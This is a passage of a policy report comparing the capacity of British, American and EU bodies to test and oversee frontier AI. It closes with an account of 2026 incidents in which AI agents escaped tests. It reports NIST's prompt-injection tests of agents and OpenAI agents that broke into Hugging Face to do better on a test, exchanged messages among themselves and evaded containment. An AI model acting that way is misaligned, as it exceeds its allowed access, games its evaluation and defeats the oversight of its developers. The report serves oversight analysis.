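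An emergency responder needs different powers from a regulator. British air accident investigators have a legal right to collect evidence, but they leave assigning blame and punishing airlines to courts and a separate aviation regulator. A similar arrangement for AI would give the National Agentic Security Unit a right to see logs and test the model after an incident, and would leave AISI's agreements on pre-release testing unchanged. The separation would be incomplete because the unit would need AISI's scientists to interpret the evidence, and companies would know this when deciding what to show them.

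Supporters of compulsory access have an answer to the fear that companies would withdraw. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The effect of such a rule would depend on how much the companies value the British market. It would do little about an agent that attacks Britain from a company's servers abroad, because that could happen even if the company sold nothing in Britain.

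Scrutiny of AISI would have to increase along with its powers. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that its July request for a meeting was still unconfirmed after almost two months. Slow replies to MPs may be acceptable from a research group, but an organisation with the power to enter companies or stop a product would need clearer duties to Parliament and someone to hear appeals against its decisions.

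## The American centre for testing AI models and the Super Intelligence Force

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the American counterpart to AISI and tests frontier models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It does similar work to AISI but is much smaller, and it has had three names in three years.

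The American centre for testing AI models began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would replace the institute, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The centre's third name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. The term covers any AI system, including ones far less capable than people.

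### Thirty people and two budget figures

The centre has 20 to 30 full-time employees, mostly computer scientists, engineers and machine learning specialists, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda. AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

Published accounts put the centre's yearly budget at either $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology projects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank on innovation policy, counts half of that loan in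 each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026, for a total of $15 million a year. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September 2026, so $10 million is probably the better estimate of the centre's current budget.

The same difference explains why two comparisons with Britain give different ratios. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts AISI's budget at about eight times the American centre's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and almost six times $15 million is just under $90 million. Both are roughly the dollar value of AISI's £66 million.

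Federal pay makes even these few posts hard to fill. The ordinary pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, and bonuses could not raise the total above $250,600. The America First Policy Institute compares this with median pay of over $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. The centre can get around some of the rules: agencies may use direct-hire authority for AI specialists until 2028, NIST can create senior scientific posts that pay more than the ordinary scale, and universities and non-profits can lend staff. But these routes mostly speed up hiring or raise pay slightly, and none comes close to matching a company's offer.

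### What the companies let it test

The centre cannot require companies to submit models, so it works through agreements. NIST (2026) said in a March presentation that companies give the centre access to models before and after release and waive their usual conditions of use so that its staff can try to break the safeguards. Both sides share the results confidentially. Separate research agreements with organisations such as METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and the think tank RAND give the centre private tests and data.

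In one series of tests, the staff used this access to check whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the files it works with. They built a copy of an office software suite, had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files, and hid the instructions there. A second system automatically searches for stronger attacks by repeatedly changing the attempts that work best. NIST reports that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones. People who have built such a test could probably also reconstruct how a real agent went wrong if they had the company's logs.

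The centre's testing agreements with AI companies have become harder to follow. The centre worked with OpenAI and Anthropic early in the administration, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. On 5 May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the government was expanding its testing agreements with industry. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. Outsiders can no longer check the terms of these agreements, though the removal does not show that the agreements ended.

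### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, but he was out within days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* states that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the government about military uses of its models. Transformer attributes the decision only partly to that quarrel. According to the department's account in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still going through the hiring process when officials chose Chris Fall instead.

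Whichever account is right, the episode will make recruitment harder. The people best qualified to test frontier models have usually worked for the companies that build them, and any of those companies may fall out with the government. Researchers thinking of leaving a well-paid job now have to consider whether they could lose the new job within a week because of a former employer's politics.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. The same week, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head of the centre while still running the rest of the institute. On 8 November, the centre still had no permanent director.

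### The June order and the halt to publication

On 2 June, between the two departures, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It directed agencies to ask leading developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release, according to ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*.

The order gave other agencies the leading role in those tests. According to a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026), the Treasury secretary and the heads of CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, must develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments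 with developers and researchers.

Classifying an assessment could help keep attackers from learning in detail how a model breaks into networks. But classification would also slow an emergency response, because a hospital or state government could not read the assessment of the system attacking it until someone with authority released a version.

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats the story and describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. The centre had published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, so the instruction came between that date and 9 June. If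 it was meant to carry out the order, it probably came after 2 June.

No public document names the official who gave the instruction. According to a report in The Information, which the Singapore news outlet CNA carried through Reuters on 12 October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If the report is correct, both already had a say in running the centre by June. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, addressed his letter of 26 June to them, so he evidently thought they could reverse the decision.

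Budd asked them to let the centre publish wherever possible. He argued that open findings help researchers, and that the reports on DeepSeek had let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese software. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick why the centre had stopped publishing what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). He did not say whether the centre was still publishing other findings, but by November the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

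Other members of Congress wanted to know how the government judged models at all. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, announced a letter from five Democratic senators, who called the response to recent Anthropic and OpenAI models haphazard. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), posted on the website of Senator Schiff, also a Democrat, asked for the standards that determine whether a model poses a national security risk. It requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This format would also suit the centre's reports, because it separates the conclusions from details that might help an attacker.

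### Answering to the White House

The October report in The Information also described a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made. On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported, citing two former government officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. GovCIO's *White House CTO Outlines Federal AI Agenda* carries a headline naming Kirsten Davies as acting National Cyber Director, so Cairncross may no longer be one of the two supervisors.

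Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise judgements about cyber attacks and biological weapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement adds to the risk. If the Commerce Department employs the scientists while a White House office directs them, Congress will find it hard to learn who changed or withheld a finding.

Supporters of the move reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience gives this some support, since the prime minister's backing helped AISI recruit and start with generous funding. Even an independent testing body is also of little use in an emergency if nobody in power listens to it.

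So far the critics have more evidence. White House involvement apparently began around April, and since then the centre has lost two directors and stopped publishing, while its appropriation is still $10 million. Some of this might have happened anyway, and the new reporting line is too recent to have affected a budget. But AISI is close to Downing Street and still published a letter in November warning about the whole industry. A similar publication from the American centre would be good evidence that the critics were wrong.

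### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It first met on 15 October and adopted its charter the same day.

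| Person | Other post | Task in the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair; helps lead work on the companies' safety accord |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | Reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of OPM | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| David Sacks | Former White House AI adviser, now outside government | Risk study |

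Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice is an outside participant, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The committee assignments come from CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

The Force must report to Trump within 120 days on the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Counting from 15 October, the report is due on 12 February 2027. The White House said the Force was also established for 120 days, so unless Trump extends it, it could end just when its recommendations need to be carried out. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised it for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

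The Force's most useful task for emergencies is working out how AI companies should warn the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their safeguards. Michael's committee is doing this work, and the charter includes the question of whether the law should require such warnings. At a later meeting, members discussed how to let banks, energy companies and emergency services report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Ekonomist, a Turkish business magazine relaying Reuters.

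The published descriptions of the Force do not mention any technical staff of its own. Its members are senior officials with large departments to run, and they would have to borrow scientists from the NSA, CISA or the testing centre to examine a model or read an agent's logs. Kupor also runs Tech Force, but Tech Force has no standing procedure for lending out its engineers. The Force can make decisions and settle disputes between departments, so it could speed up the second step in mobilisation, the decision to send someone, though it does not add to the number of people available to go.

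On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Trump has separately asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI risks. A company facing an incident might not know which of these groups to call.

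### AI expertise in other agencies

The government also has in-house expertise outside the testing centre. Since before the June order, the centre has chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose members are the NSA, the Pentagon, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security (including CISA). These agencies hold the secret knowledge that weapons-related tests require. TRAINS could become the basis of a roster for AI emergencies because its members already test models together, but its published goals cover only research, testing and sharing findings, not responding to incidents.

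The NSA probably has the most people who understand offensive hacking, and the June order gives it the central role in judging models' cyber abilities. The size of its AI staff is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many people it could spare. Its experts would also be busy during any large cyber attack.

The Energy Department's national laboratories have large computers, scientists with security clearances, and practice at responding to emergencies through NEST. They are now the centre of the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the mission as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry and the laboratories. Nextgov's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that 24 companies had joined by December 2025. Townhall's opinion article *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at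 Cancer* (2026) reports that developers have promised the mission $2.4 billion worth of computing. That is 240 times the testing centre's yearly appropriation. Scientists who use AI to design materials would not automatically know how to investigate a misbehaving agent, but they would learn faster than most new recruits.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* requires the Pentagon to have a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026. Its members are the deputy secretary and the second-ranking officers of the armed services, who are decision-makers rather than technicians. The department's Responsible AI Division, whose job is closer to the technical work, had only 3 of its 10 posts filled. Equipment is also short. In 2025 the military command for the Middle East bought 28 advanced AI chips for its classified network, and its chief data officer said he knew of no one else in the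 department with that capacity. Commercial data centres use tens of thousands of the same chips.

Civilian agencies have lost staff, including the 63 people who worked on AI at the IRS and about a third of CISA's workforce. IFP reports that CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer, whose main duty is to promote the use of AI. Most of these posts rest on White House policy rather than law, so a future president could abolish them with a memo.

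### Proposals to enlarge and protect the centre

The main bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. At a hearing the next month, Kratsios agreed that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" and said it should recruit experts for temporary tours of duty.

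IFP estimated the centre's costs from the tasks the administration gave it in the 2025 AI Action Plan. A minimal version would cost $26 million a year, and one that could do all the tasks, including frequent tests of American and foreign models, would cost $84 million. The America First Policy Institute proposes $50–100 million. The president requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, but IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how quickly cyber abilities were growing.

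IFP's assumptions make it possible to convert these sums into people. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, adds 10% for other overheads, and then adds 18% for contracts and computing:

people = budget ÷ ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18)

| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | People it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Current appropriation | 22 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 44 |
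| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's fully equipped centre | 185 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate | 220 |

The first row is close to the centre's real size, so the formula is at least roughly right. Keeping four experts on duty day and night takes about 22 people, which is the centre's entire current staff. With H.R. 9363's $20 million, the centre could staff that rota and still have 22 people for testing. Only the larger budgets would allow both an emergency team and the Action Plan's full programme.

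The Commerce Department could enlarge the centre without a new law by taking money from NIST's other laboratories. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that roughly 70% of it is flexible. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible portion. IFP also favours a bill to create a NIST foundation, which could accept money from industry and charities for fellowships and partnerships. The foundation might attract good people, but it would also make the testers partly dependent on companies whose products they test.

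The America First Policy Institute's plan comes closest to an emergency service. Among other roles, it would make the centre a "technical strike team" that gives other agencies hands-on help. It also proposes a Tech Force Reserve, whose members would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. The reserve would start with a $100 million programme at the Pentagon. Like other call-up reserves, it would have problems with double counting and conflicts of interest.

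Conservatives and liberals both want Congress to protect the centre from politics, but for different reasons. The America First Policy Institute worries that a future Democratic president would use it to promote diversity policies, though it acknowledges that the centre has not worked on any. Critics of the present administration worry that the centre's findings will be toned down. A law that only establishes the centre would make it harder to abolish, but would not stop a White House official from replacing its director or holding back a report. To prevent that, the law would also need to give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish unclassified summaries.

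### Relying on the companies

President Trump instead prefers what he calls "tremendous self-policing". In the voluntary accord of 29 September, leading AI companies agreed, among other things, to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Townhall argues that this is better than years of rulemaking by agencies that move much more slowly than AI, and that it avoids a halt that would help China. It also says the same evaluators could check further promises without a new agency.

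The argument can be made more strongly than Townhall makes it. The companies already employ most of the people who understand frontier models. An evaluator inside a laboratory can also watch models that the company uses internally for months before release. AISI's directors identified the lack of such monitoring as the main gap in their own testing. A larger government centre would not close that gap if it saw only nearly finished models.

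The administration had not said by early November how it would monitor whether the companies keep their promises, though Clayton's working group has begun to discuss the question. Ekonomist notes that companies often disclosed this year's incidents weeks or months after they happened, and some only after independent researchers had found them. Evaluators inside the laboratories may improve on that record if they can report directly to the government. In that case the government will need enough experts of its own to understand the reports and decide what to do the same day.

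The companies also cannot see one another's tests. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. A public body with access to all the companies could tell a cautious one whether its rivals were taking the same precautions, if it had the staff to check and permission to share what it found.

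## The European Union's AI Office and its panel of scientists

The European Union's AI Office can legally require AI companies to answer its questions and let it test their models. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which created it in 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Office supervises companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many tasks. National authorities enforce the Act's rules for most other AI systems.

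Developers of the most advanced models have the heaviest duties. They must tell the Commission when they are building such a model, have outside experts test it, and report serious incidents. They must also reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers of large-scale harm such as a chemical attack or the loss of human control over the model. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

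Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff but needs each company's consent to test a model. The EU established its legal powers first and has since been trying to hire enough experts to use them.

### About 40 people for the most advanced models

In early August 2026 the AI Office had about 145 staff, according to a Commission official cited in the Swedish news article *EU blir världens AI-polis* ("The EU becomes the world's AI police") in Dagens PS. Only about half of them enforced the AI Act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people worked in the two enforcement units, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety, which covers the most advanced models.

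Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the safety unit, while Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gives a figure of more than 40. She also told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The unit therefore has at least 21 technical staff, about a fifth as many as AISI.

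AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was gaining "an additional 38 people". These 38 may be the staff of the existing safety unit, which is almost exactly that size. The recruitment drive the Commission announced that month would not bring in new staff until 2027.

The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico. The Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, ran the unit in the meantime. The vacancy covered about 17 of the 24 months between the Act becoming law and the Commission gaining its powers over model developers. Matthieu Delescluse, a neuroscientist by training who had worked on EU telecoms policy, took over in January 2026 without direct experience in AI safety. The Commission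 has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) sets out the recruitment terms. About 40 people could join the two enforcement units during 2027, if the budget allows. They would include technologists, lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, but the Commission has not said how many of each. Contracts last one year at first and can run for six years in total. If all 40 joined and nobody left, the two units would grow by 56%, to 111 people.

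Applicants had until 8 September 2026 to express interest and had to register in the EU's general recruitment system. The Commission keeps the expressions of interest in a separate database, which officials search whenever a post opens. The best matches may then have to pass a multiple-choice test and an interview. Like the lists OPM circulates for Tech Force, the database gives managers candidates to consider but doesn't guarantee that any will still be available.

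Only EU citizens can apply, which rules out most American and British researchers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also reports pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although one expert it quotes doubts that any formal rule requires this. Dagens PS attributes slow recruitment largely to rigid EU salary scales, which make it hard to compete with pay at AI companies. AISI adds a talent allowance to ordinary civil service pay, but the Commission's call mentions no such supplement and refers applicants to the EU's general staff rules.

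### A roster of 60 scientists

The Commission can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It appointed them on 1 June 2026 for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They focus mainly on general-purpose models and also advise national authorities.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The appointments came almost 15 months later. The European Commission chose members from applicants to a public call, based on expertise, independence and balance between countries. If enough qualified people apply, each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) gets between one and three members. At least 48 of the 60 members must be nationals of those countries. Qualified applicants who are not chosen go on a reserve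 list.

These limits apply to members' nationality, not where they work. Several researchers at the University of Cambridge are members, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who became the panel's chair.

Members cannot work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their term. They must declare their own interests and the relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The restriction on ties to providers protects independence more clearly than Tech Force's arrangement with managers on leave from AI companies, but it also excludes many of the people who know the newest models best.

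The panel is a list of experts the Commission can call on, not a reserve kept on standby. Members keep their ordinary jobs, and the Commission consults them before assigning a task. They promise to answer its messages and, once they accept a task, to put in the necessary effort. A typical task takes one lead member, called a rapporteur, and two contributors, so 20 tasks at once would occupy the whole panel.

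The Commission pays panel members when they carry out a task that the AI Office has requested. The regulation leaves the fee to the Commission's general rules. For work that members start themselves, it covers only travel and some living expenses. This seems a poor incentive, because members may notice a danger before the Office does.

### How an alert reaches the Office

The panel's strongest tool is a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a systemic risk. Under the 2025 regulation, it works as follows:

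1. Some members decide to prepare an alert. They do not have to wait for the Office to ask.
2. If they need a company's documents, the rapporteur can ask the Office to obtain them. A third of the panel, or 20 members, must support the request, and the Office has two weeks to decide on it.
3. At least 31 of the 60 members vote to issue the alert.
4. The panel sends the alert and its reasons through a secure online system.
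5. Within two weeks, the Office either closes the alert or decides to use its powers. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so a request for more information restarts the wait.
6. Before using its powers, the Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. Three panel members then advise on what to do.

The regulation sets no deadline for drafting an alert or voting on it, and a company needs time to find its documents. An alert that relies on those documents could therefore spend four weeks with the Office alone. By comparison, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve must answer a member state within 48 hours. Voting could be quicker if the panel adopts a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless enough members object. The regulation allows this procedure, but it is unclear whether it would apply to alerts.

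This timetable suits a risk that builds up over months, such as a new model that gives unusually good advice on making pathogens, but it is far too slow for an AI agent that is already breaking into networks. The Office can, however, question a company as soon as officials read about an incident, without waiting for the panel.

The panel had apparently not issued an alert by late November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the panel's chair and vice-chair discussed cooperation with the Act's other advisory bodies, and mentions no alert. This omission is weak evidence, because the regulation does not list alerts among the documents the Commission must publish.

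### Four months of questions

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) summarises the Commission's escalating powers over model developers. The Commission can also interview company staff during investigations, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

| Power | What it allows | Announced use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents and answers | Two rounds of questions |
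| Evaluate a model | Get access and test it, with outside experts if necessary | None |
| Order measures | Require safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. The leading developers' turnover is well above €500 million.

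The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. The letters asked about security, outside testing and how companies monitor models after release. Another set of letters went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

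On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Three days later, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked full information. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission did not know how many incidents had occurred or which had affected Europe, and it had learned of some from the press.

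The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

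### Staff or procedure

The Office sent its first questions 22 days after gaining its powers, but took 96 days to send the detailed ones about the incidents. The companies answered 18 days later. A handful of people could have written the November letter within days of the incidents becoming public, so a staff shortage does not explain most of the wait.

The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", informal talks with companies about how they assess and reduce risks, its "first tool of choice". It uses its formal powers when those talks are not enough. In October, Euronews reported that the Office had judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

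The law is also uncertain. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Commission could argue that developers of the most advanced models must also assess the risks of their internal research. The Commission needs lawyers to settle that question, and a mistake could have serious consequences, because President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

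Limited staffing probably slowed the work at other points. On 9 November, 11 weeks after the Office sent its August letters, Virkkunen said it was still analysing the answers. The officials who read those answers presumably also hold the compliance dialogues and follow new models.

Staffing will matter more if the Commission starts to test models itself. The safety unit may have barely enough technical staff to keep four experts on duty day and night. The Commission can appoint panel members to run evaluations, but it must then take them off any panel task that might compromise their independence. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

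### Is the Office ready?

In its guidance on the August powers, the European Commission said it had built the "structures and competencies" it needed to use them. It added that the dialogues would continue and perhaps intensify. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed its code of practice on managing risks, though Meta refused.

Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast changes (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

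In an open letter, three policy groups, with support from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the EU needs to be able to check companies' claims about, for example, test results and how much computing a model used, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Virkkunen's admission that the Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers supports this. More staff would help to check what companies report, but not incidents that the companies themselves had not noticed, which Virkkunen said sometimes happened.

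Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not respond to headlines by putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. The safety unit has about 40 people, so each large investigation will take attention away from other work.

According to Lawfare, Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet also thinks the task probably requires more than 150 people. Contracts that end after six years would make a team of that size hard to keep. Even if all 160 people stayed for the full six years, the Office would have to replace about 27 a year.

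## How governments handled the AI agent incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents acted against real organisations and people without instructions to do so, mostly while developers were training or testing them. The dates of three incidents show that governments lost time before anyone noticed the agents, before anyone told the government, and before qualified people began examining the evidence. More government experts would mainly have shortened the last delay.

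### The Hugging Face breach

On Saturday 11 July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Over the next two days, they spread to several internal systems. The agents were trying to do better on the test. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It had also switched off some safeguards to find out how much the models could do.

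The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission | About −46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that the agents caused; testing later resumes | −6 |
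| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, reports it to law enforcement and tells the public | 5 at most |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups publish reports | 46 |
| 9 September | A Senate subcommittee chairman demands answers | 60 |

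OpenAI had the earliest chance to stop the agents, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know what the other team had seen in May, or that the agents were leaving messages for one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring software, which checks the models' written reasoning for problems, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved the software using lessons from the incident.

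Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in the week beginning 13 July, two to five days after it started, with help from AI software that sorts security alerts, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI learned of its agents' activity only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face had therefore given the government fairly early notice, but investigators did not know who the attacker was, and the records that could identify it were at OpenAI.

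It is less clear what OpenAI itself told the government. On 23 July, Combs (2026) could not establish whether the company had informed federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment (*Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). A White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

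OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the breach as an AI incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined laws in California, New York and Illinois that define a "critical safety incident" identically. Most of the definition requires actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can also trigger a report, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The breach caused no physical injury and limited financial harm, so the catastrophe condition was hard to meet. Even a company that had to report could satisfy these laws with little more than a date and a short summary.

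### Who examined the evidence

As far as the published accounts show, private organisations did all the technical investigation. Hugging Face analysed its own logs and brought in outside forensic specialists. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, to assess the agents' behaviour. OpenAI (2026) named these partners in late July and mentioned no public body. The FBI may have examined some of the evidence without announcing it.

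OpenAI's technical report ran to 37 pages and the METR and Redwood report to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at the company, and METR said it took no payment, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The researchers found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

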